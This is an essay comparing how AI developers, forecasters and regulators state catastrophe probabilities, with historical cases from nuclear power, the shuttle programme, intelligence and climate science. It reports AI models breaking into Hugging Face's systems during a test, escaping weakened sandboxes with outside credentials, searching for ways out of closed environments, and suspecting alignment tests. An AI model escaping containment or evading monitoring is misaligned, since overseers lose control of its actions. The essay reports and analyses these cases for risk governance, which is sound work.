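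Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a 50% estimate for superintelligent AI in a TIME essay, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. He said the number was not precise and used it to convey that researchers had not settled several of the most basic disputes about AI safety. He did not expect them to do so before it was too late to change course, so he wanted to pause development now.

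An unsettled dispute doesn't by itself justify a probability of 50%. Irving's argument against waiting for better evidence doesn't depend on the exact figure, but governments would still have to decide whether the risk was large enough to justify a pause.

Gowers had been writing about extinction risk before Coxon resigned, and started again when the subject suddenly became popular. He admits that he had avoided thinking about it because he feared where it might lead. He didn't know how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everybody within five years and made no serious effort to prevent it. He says that estimate is not extreme in some circles.

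He describes the debate as layers, in which people's first objections have standard answers, those answers have replies, and so on. He had realised that his own reasons for not worrying belonged to the first layer. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, for example, he had argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He hopes that readers who dismiss the risk will at least learn the usual answers to their objections, and he says he is far too uncertain to recommend a position of his own. He takes the danger seriously without asking readers to trust a percentage, but his essay is many times longer than Hubinger's reply and could not have been used as a headline.

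### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, reached about 6 million with his post, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 1 million. paddo thinks the difference came from the replies. Employers had mostly stayed silent in the earlier cases, but this time senior colleagues publicly said the warning was accurate, and one of them gave a probability.

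That is plausible, but several other things had changed too. Harford suggests that the timing, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, mattered, and wonders whether Hubinger's cheerful exclamation mark helped. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow down automated AI development. The Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that people had long been giving versions of this warning.

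Because this is a single case, nobody can separate the effect of the number from those of the resignation, the support from colleagues and the summer's incidents. The number certainly influenced the coverage, since journalists at CBS, Fox Business and elsewhere put it in their headlines. Its influence on Congress is harder to judge, because lawmakers who never repeated the 10% may still have read it, and Luna called for a special session the day after both warnings appeared.

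X's records would show how quickly Coxon's posts were spreading in the 83 minutes before Hubinger replied. If they were already on course for tens of millions of views, the warning did not need the probability to become famous. According to paddo, Sanders was already drafting his pause legislation before Coxon resigned, so neither the warning nor the probability can have prompted it, though either could have won it more support.

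## How AI developers and funders have used probabilities in decisions

In September 2025, a year before Hubinger gave his figure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher one. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he replied "I really hate that term" and put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Anthropic kept training more capable models. People who think AI might be disastrous also lead several other developers, but their companies do not use such estimates to decide what to train and release.

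### What the executives meant

Amodei's 25% covered more than extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes it to cover badly misused AI and threats to the systems that societies depend on, as well as existential risks. He had told Fortune (2023) that the chance of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%", and on another occasion he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, presents the 10% to 25% range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower outcome.

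Amodei also spoke of a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a merely disappointing future, so he was probably dividing the possibilities roughly into good and bad.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%, Axios reports. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, declined to give the podcaster Lex Fridman a number in 2025 because it would imply too much precision, though he thought the risk was above zero and probably not negligible. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Fridman that the underlying risk was fairly high, but that he was optimistic because he expected people to work together to prevent a catastrophe if one looked likely. Publicising this kind of optimism could be counterproductive, since people who find it reassuring may not make the effort it relies on.

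Amodei has explained why he builds AI all the same. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that he and his colleagues had come to believe while at OpenAI that they needed to build this important technology well, because the models are unpredictable and hard to control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace.

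For a company that reasons this way, the important quantity is how much its own work changes the risk:

change in risk = P(catastrophe if the company continues) − P(catastrophe if it stops)

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 25% if an AI company continues its work. If less careful rivals would take its place, the probability might be 27% if it stopped, so continuing would lower the risk by two percentage points. If its departure would slow the race, the probability might be 22% if it stopped, so continuing would raise the risk by three points. Amodei's 25% is compatible with either case, so it isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic should exist. Executives also need to defend an estimate of the risk if their company stopped, but those who give a p(doom) rarely mention one.

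Developers also have a financial interest in continuing to build AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, describes the core of the business as using AI to improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The safety and commercial arguments therefore both favour continuing. The safety argument may still be right, but the financial interest is a good reason for someone outside the company to check it.

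### Capability thresholds

Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds by naming abilities that would call for stronger precautions, and gives no maximum probability of catastrophe for any threshold. One such ability is to give people with only an undergraduate-level scientific background significant help with chemical or biological weapons. The company recommends that developers of a system with this ability make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. For systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, the argument should be that the systems won't cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

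These statements describe probabilities without numbers. A rise in the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk but adds only a tenth of a percentage point, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is significant. Anthropic defines its threshold for the automation of its own research much more exactly. The company will consider it reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Another trigger is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that was plausibly caused by AI.

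Earlier versions of the policy came closer to a limit on risk, because they committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the third version, released in February, Anthropic (2026) separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. GovAI, a research group in AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It also warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

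OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly bars the release of a model with a "High" dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too. An internal group recommends which safeguards would be sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Like OpenAI's framework, it depends on a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

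These systems have affected decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as the background: OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A test result and an accident therefore interrupted work on a leading model, which no executive's p(doom) is known to have done.

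People with very different p(doom)s can support these thresholds, as they can the rules the US senators preferred, but somebody still has to decide where to set the thresholds.

### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also publishes an overall judgement of the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It began with a trial report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which METR reviewed independently. The ratings are all in words:

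| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use that summer | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Hubinger was one of the two internal reviewers of the first report. His later estimate of more than 10% is consistent with it, because the report covered the models of 2025, while he was mainly thinking of superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Someone can sincerely rate the risk from today's model as "low" and put p(doom) at 25% for the whole future of AI.

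In its June rating, Anthropic (2026) described the risk from Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its safety documentation but "very low" in the detailed section. It later changed the summary to "very low", but did not say in the correction how much lower a probability that meant than "low".

Two months later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in which models had misbehaved during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

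This explanation combines likelihood with analytic confidence, but greater uncertainty can raise a very low probability. Suppose a company puts a risk at 0.1%. An accident then persuades it that there is a 10% chance its monitoring is much worse than it thought, in which case the risk is 5%. Averaged over both possibilities, its estimate is now 0.59% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%), almost six times as high, even though the company still thinks 0.1% is probably right. If Anthropic had given numbers, readers could see whether it had made a change of this size or a much smaller one.

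The reasoning behind the August rating is structured like Carlsmith's. Anthropic's Risk Report for that month divides misalignment into types, such as problems the company already knows about and hidden ones that affect nearly everything a model does. For each type, Anthropic considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would cause and whether the company would stop it in time. Anthropic judged hidden, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but thought that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

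Words like these can't be multiplied. If "very unlikely" means 1% and the chance of failing to prevent the harm is 30%, the combined risk is 0.3%. If the figures are 0.01% and 10%, it is 0.001%, 300 times lower. The report also depends heavily on a claim that the models probably can't hide dangerous plans from the company's monitoring. If that claim is false, hidden misalignment is more likely and the company is also less likely to catch it. Carlsmith's estimate also had correlated steps, but his readers could work out how much the correlation mattered.

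Some of the evidence behind these verbal judgments is numerical. In November, Help Net Security reported on tests in which Anthropic gave models a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them from reaching anything outside. Mythos 5.2, the new model, used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. As with Casagrande's test scores, other people could repeat these measurements. But the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. There is also no formula for converting the 3.1% rate into a probability of catastrophe.

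### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already use safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI systems' new abilities make them hard to analyse as rigorously as a nuclear reactor.

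By November, OpenAI required one review before its staff could start using a research model and another before public release. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes what it relies on at each stage. Research models work in closed environments without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models constantly search these environments for ways out. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

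The 35 seconds measure how fast the brake works, not how likely staff are to notice a problem in time to use it, which is probably less certain. Reviewers of a safety case can at least find this gap by asking for evidence about detection as well as stopping. They couldn't see it in a single probability for the whole system. But they still need a standard for accepting the case, and "safe enough" is as open to interpretation as "low".

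### Extinction in a share prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus that a company must file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. More than 90 of its roughly 300 pages are warnings about possible losses. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the main sentence on extinction, where the company wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside Anthropic that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company attached no probability to this warning.

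Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company is playing down the danger to sound normal. The wording supports him, because Anthropic told investors that people have concerns but not whether it shares them or what its chief executive had said about a 25% chance. Its lawyers could reasonably reply that a personal guess about the future of AI is not a finding about the business.

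A long list of risks in a company's filing is poor evidence that any one of them is probable, because companies list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders. Most journalists were struck by how much Anthropic admitted in its IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the filing's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody thinks is likely to cause a global catastrophe, is 50,400 words long.

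Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. This warning concerns the size of the loss, not its likelihood. Still, a developer that can't insure against a catastrophe will leave most of the cost to other people, which weakens the case for letting the developer alone decide how much risk is acceptable.

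### The case for numerical limits

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that developers should define the risk they are willing to accept as a probability of a given amount of harm over a given period. A company might decide, for example, that its models must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing more than 1,000 deaths. Nuclear reactor regulators have long used such limits. By setting a number, the company would commit itself before it knew which models it wanted to release, and outsiders could challenge the number.

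Koessler and her co-authors did not want companies to base release decisions directly on such limits, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They proposed that companies use the limits to set capability thresholds, then base decisions on those thresholds. A guess would still influence the result, but everyone could see it. If the estimates improved, companies could use the limits more directly.

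A limit on each developer's risk of causing an existential catastrophe would have to be strict, because the risk accumulates across developers and years. If five developers each run an independent risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or almost 40%. If each keeps its risk to 0.1% a year, the chance is about 5%. The limit for each developer therefore depends on how many developers there are, and a developer that considers only its own models will set it too high.

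Nobody could confirm from experience, soon enough to be useful, that a company was meeting even the looser standard. A regulator would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 0.1%, so estimates would have to come from models of how accidents and attacks happen.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to build such models for cyberattacks. Its researchers divide the risk into quantities such as the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Experts then estimate how much an AI system with certain test scores would change each quantity. In a made-up example, 100 groups attempt a serious attack each year and 0.1% succeed, which gives an average of one success every ten years. If AI increases the number of groups to 150 and their success rate to 0.2%, the average becomes three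 every ten years. A company could then see whether keeping out new attackers or making each attack harder would reduce the risk more.

This approach works best for harms that resemble past ones, because the experts can base their estimates on security companies' records of attackers and losses. No comparable records exist for an AI system that turns against its developers, so the calculation would rest on the same kind of judgement as Carlsmith's premises. A company that estimates its own risk also has a motive to choose figures just below the limit. Independent estimates would reduce this problem, but they can differ widely, as those of the superforecasters and AI experts did.

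The European Union does not require AI developers to express risk estimates as numbers. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of four main kinds of harm: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They may express the estimates as percentages and sums of money, or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". They must also decide in advance what risk they will accept, using measurable levels that they define mainly by what a model can do.

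OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet both the European rules and a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk. The Californian law uses numbers to describe the size of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but not its probability. A developer can therefore comply with both sets of rules without saying whether "unlikely" means 10% or 0.01%.

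### Prizes for changing a funder's probabilities

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for work that changed its forecasts about AI. Its managers thought they might be badly wrong, and that correcting their views would change how they spent the fund's money. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI was developed by 2070. They offered $500,000 for work that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. They set similar targets for their forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

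The contest offered the same prize for the two largest changes in probability, although the reassuring one required weaker evidence. Moving from 15% to 3% takes evidence that is about six times as likely if AGI turns out to be safe as if it leads to catastrophe. Moving from 15% to 75% takes evidence that is 17 times as likely if AGI leads to catastrophe as if it turns out to be safe.

An institution's probability can also hide disagreement among its staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the fund's managers, was among the five people who announced the contest. In his earlier review of Carlsmith's report, his figures implied a risk of about 2% if the necessary AI systems became possible by 2070. If he still held that view, an entrant who persuaded his colleagues of it would have won $1.5 million.

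Nobody won the large prizes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the contest closed, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy, which had employed Carlsmith to write his report, ran a replacement contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043, or about the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges chose the essays they found most useful, and no prize depended on moving a probability past a threshold.

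They divided the money among six winners, most of whom argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than many people at Open Philanthropy feared. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to three economists who argued that interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed a common comparison between AI training and human evolution. Bates's essay, which estimated 1.6%, won $25,000.

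The judges cautioned that they had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected. They did not announce a revised probability or a change to any grant. Some of Open Philanthropy's staff may have become less worried after reading the essays, but the contest had no thresholds like the Future Fund's that would have required them to say so.

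## Earlier disputes over numbers in nuclear, space, intelligence and climate risk

Engineers, intelligence analysts and climate scientists have disagreed for decades about whether to put numbers on dangers they couldn't measure directly. Anthropic's use of "low" and OpenAI's use of "sufficiently minimized" to describe risk raise the same question.

In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study of how much harm a major reactor accident could do, but it had no method for calculating how likely one was. Some experts refused to estimate the probability because a figure would encourage the idea that anyone could know it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the commission later hired a contractor to calculate it. The commission didn't believe the contractor's lowest estimate, which was 1 in 10¹⁶ per year, or one catastrophe in about 700,000 times the age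 of the universe.

### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its probabilities

In 1972, the commission tried again, with the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen in charge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. No commercial US reactor core had ever melted, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of smaller failures.

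Nuclear engineers used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows the consequences forward. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, so each path through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The engineers often knew how frequently pumps and valves failed, so they could estimate the probability of a system failure that nobody had seen.

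Suppose a cooling system has two pumps and needs only one. If each pump fails on 1 in 100 occasions, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from bad maintenance that disables both at once, the system fails on about 1 in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the correlated steps in Carlsmith's argument raise the same difficulty.

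The team estimated that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance per year. They thought most melts would kill nobody, and put the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people at 1 in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The executive summary featured this comparison and others with plane crashes and hurricanes. In its notes, the team said that the reactor probabilities could be five times too high or too low. The comparisons left out cancers that would appear years later.

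### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation in 1975, therefore asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the margins of error were too narrow. Some defenders of the study agreed that the margins were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had probably overstated the risk by a factor of 12, and that its margins of error were too small by a factor of 13.

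The review's most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and had evidence that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, the chance was 1 in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred affected all the rods, it was 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean, 1 in a billion. The ordinary mean would have been 500 times higher, at 1 in 2 million. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Anyone averaging the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers faces the same choice of mean, with equally large effects.

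The panel considered subjective probabilities necessary, provided that analysts labelled them clearly and stated their limits. Their example was horse racing, where the final betting odds match the results very well over many races because experienced people set them. They trusted such judgements least when nobody had relevant experience, as with the bursting of a reactor's main pressure vessel. They also pointed out that Rasmussen's team had used personal judgement only for individual steps in estimating the chance of a core melt, and that many of those steps involved equipment that engineers knew well.

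Most p(doom) estimates are overall guesses of the kind Rasmussen's team avoided. Carlsmith's estimate is better structured, but his premises are more like the pressure vessel than the pumps, whose failures engineers could count. There are no data on how often people stop advanced AI systems that seek power.

On 18 January 1979, the commission accepted the panel's findings. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. But it also supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study to compare designs or types of accident, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. They had to include the Lewis review with any copy they sent out.

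Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and confusing instruments led the operators to make the problem worse. Rasmussen's team had studied a different reactor design and had not predicted this exact sequence, but they had found that small leaks and human error were major sources of risk. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not adequately reflect the team's finding.

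According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), probabilistic risk assessment had been abandoned for two months when the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island brought it back into use. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment. The commission published a new study of five plants in 1990, after a formal peer review. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using the method wherever the data were good enough, while keeping its older safety rules.

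Three Mile Island tested the study's list of dangers better than its main estimate of the probability of a core melt. If similar reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt. The top of its range, 1 in 4,000, implied a chance of about 12%. The accident was therefore evidence for the higher figure, but limited evidence, because a core melt was only about five times as likely under that figure.

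People have continued to dispute whether reactor risk assessments include every important source of risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, called later assessments by plant owners too optimistic, partly because they ignored the used fuel stored in pools. The 1975 study had concluded that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk, but the Lewis panel was not convinced. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to core melts in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Even with good data on pumps and valves, analysts can leave out something important, and this is a larger problem for AI, where they know less about which failures to include.

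### Shuttle managers and engineers

NASA had used fault trees in the 1960s but began to move away from them because the results were so uncertain. Its managers still stated probabilities. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

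The estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as much:

| Source of estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman, counting only problems not yet discovered | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

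Engineers did not all agree, and those who worked for the manufacturer were much more optimistic than the others.

Feynman's own figure was a rough estimate, but he explained how he reached it, so anyone who disagrees can see which assumption to dispute. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 of those failures in the first half of that period. Engineers had fixed many of the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant one surprise in every 500 uses of an engine.

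A safety officer had also counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's boosters, a rate of about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

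Feynman was most critical of how officials interpreted near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints on earlier flights, and he wrote that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. On one flight the gas had eroded a third of a seal's radius, and tests showed that a seal failed only when the damage was three times as deep. Officials took this to mean that they had a safety factor of three. But the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers didn't understand what was happening.

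NASA redesigned the joints and did not fly another shuttle for more than two and a half years. It had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, by the time it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if the risk was 1 in 100,000. Few disputes about small probabilities are resolved this clearly, and this one was resolved only because NASA kept launching shuttles.

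The split at NASA between worried engineers and more confident managers is a poor analogy for Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger and their employers. Samuel Marks said that senior employees of AI developers were generally the most concerned, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. AI researchers also have no record comparable to the 2,900 rocket flights for estimating risk.

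Feynman's point about near misses applies much better to AI. When a model breaks out of a test environment and does little harm, a developer could treat the mild outcome as proof that its precautions work. Feynman would have asked why the model got out at all. Anthropic was closer to his approach than to NASA's when it raised its risk rating after its models misbehaved in hacking tests.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

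In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts who had approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other analysts on his board what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

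A follow-up report repeated the phrase anyway. The attack never came, which couldn't show whose odds had been best.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to fix the problem with a chart that matched words to percentages. Their first version had 11 levels, but they decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and cut it to five. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", disliked the idea, and one accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". He never got the agencies to print the chart in their reports.

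He also wanted analysts to stop putting adjectives in front of "possibility". He wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, to signal that readers should make contingency plans. One of the phrases he wanted to ban was "a distinct possibility", which Yoshua Bengio used in his 2023 statement to the Senate.

Official US guidelines since 2015 have included a scale like Kent's, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has one too:

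| Kent's chart | US intelligence guidelines | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: above 99% |
| No term | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: above 90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: above 66% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: below 33% |
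| No term | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: below 10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Remote: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: below 1% |

These scales suit questions about invasions and rainfall better than questions about extinction, because the intelligence guidelines have no term for a probability below 1% and the climate panel has only one. Jeffrey Friedman, who ran many of the experiments on such wording, describes the US guidelines in Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War* as "sort of using numbers, sort of not". He also says people still confuse how likely something is with how confident they are in the estimate.

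### The bin Laden estimates

Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, conflicting estimates of the probability that he was there confused President Obama. Accounts differ on the lowest estimate, which some put at 60% and others at 30% or 40%. Kay writes in *The Point Of Probabilities* that the CIA team's leader was 95% certain, most people said about 80% and some went as low as 40%. Obama decided that the odds were 50-50.

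In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman objected that this gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. He would have given the president a weighted average and a separate statement of how much confidence people had in it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure, and that the statement of confidence is most useful when it covers how much new information could change that figure.

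An average of the estimates that bin Laden was in the compound would have been clearer, though it would have left out the CIA deputy director's reasons for doubt. President Obama thought the chance was about 50% and still ordered the raid, which found bin Laden there, so the difference between 50% and 80% may not have mattered.

Averaging is much harder to defend for AI catastrophe because the result depends so heavily on the weights. If one adviser says 0.01% and another says 90%, the average is 45% with equal weights, about 9% if the second adviser gets a tenth of the weight, and less than 1% if the second gets a hundredth. Obama could favour advisers who had been right about similar intelligence, but no one has a record of being right about superintelligence.

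### The climate panel's two scales

The climate panel tries to keep likelihood and confidence separate by using a scale for each. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome, while the confidence scale describes how good the evidence for a finding is and how much experts agree.

In the panel's 2007 assessment, likelihood and confidence were hard to tell apart because both scales used numbers. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) lists "very high confidence" as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, which is almost the same number as for "very likely". The panel's three working groups also used the scales differently. The group on physical science relied mainly on likelihood, while the group on climate impacts relied mainly on confidence.

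The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change discovered that its report had wrongly described Himalayan glaciers as very likely to disappear by 2035. The United Nations and the panel asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council's review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), criticised the panel's second working group for expressing high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to disprove. It recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and explaining the basis for each probability.

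The panel welcomed the review that October and changed its rules. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* keeps both scales but removes the numbers from the confidence scale. Authors choose a confidence level from "very low" to "very high" after considering the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. They can still base a likelihood on expert opinion as well as on statistics and models. The new rules gave authors a common system, but the experiments with almost 11,000 people showed that readers still misjudged the likelihood terms.

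Few p(doom)s would meet the InterAcademy Council's standard. Lina Khan's 15% had no defined outcome and no stated basis. Ord defined his outcome and explained his reasoning, but he had no equivalent of the temperature records and physical models that support a climate projection. A report on AI could still follow the panel's example by stating that surveyed researchers gave a median of 5% and that confidence in this figure is very low. The author would need to explain that low confidence means the risk could be much higher or much lower, because some readers would otherwise take "very low" as reassurance.

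### What AI developers and forecasters could borrow

The nuclear regulator's distinction between absolute and relative risk is probably the most useful idea for AI developers. A company can be very uncertain about the chance of a disaster and still know which weakness to fix first. Suppose its engineers think a model is three times as likely to escape by using a stolen password as by breaking its sandbox, but don't know whether an escaped model would cause a catastrophe 10% or 0.001% of the time. If that chance is the same for both kinds of escape, the password weakness is three times as dangerous, and they should fix it first.

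The comparison fails if the unknown chance differs between the two dangers. It would not help a government decide whether to worry more about terrorists using AI or AI systems acting on their own, because those dangers lead to catastrophe in different ways. It also can't show whether a company should stop training a model altogether, since that depends on the absolute risk.

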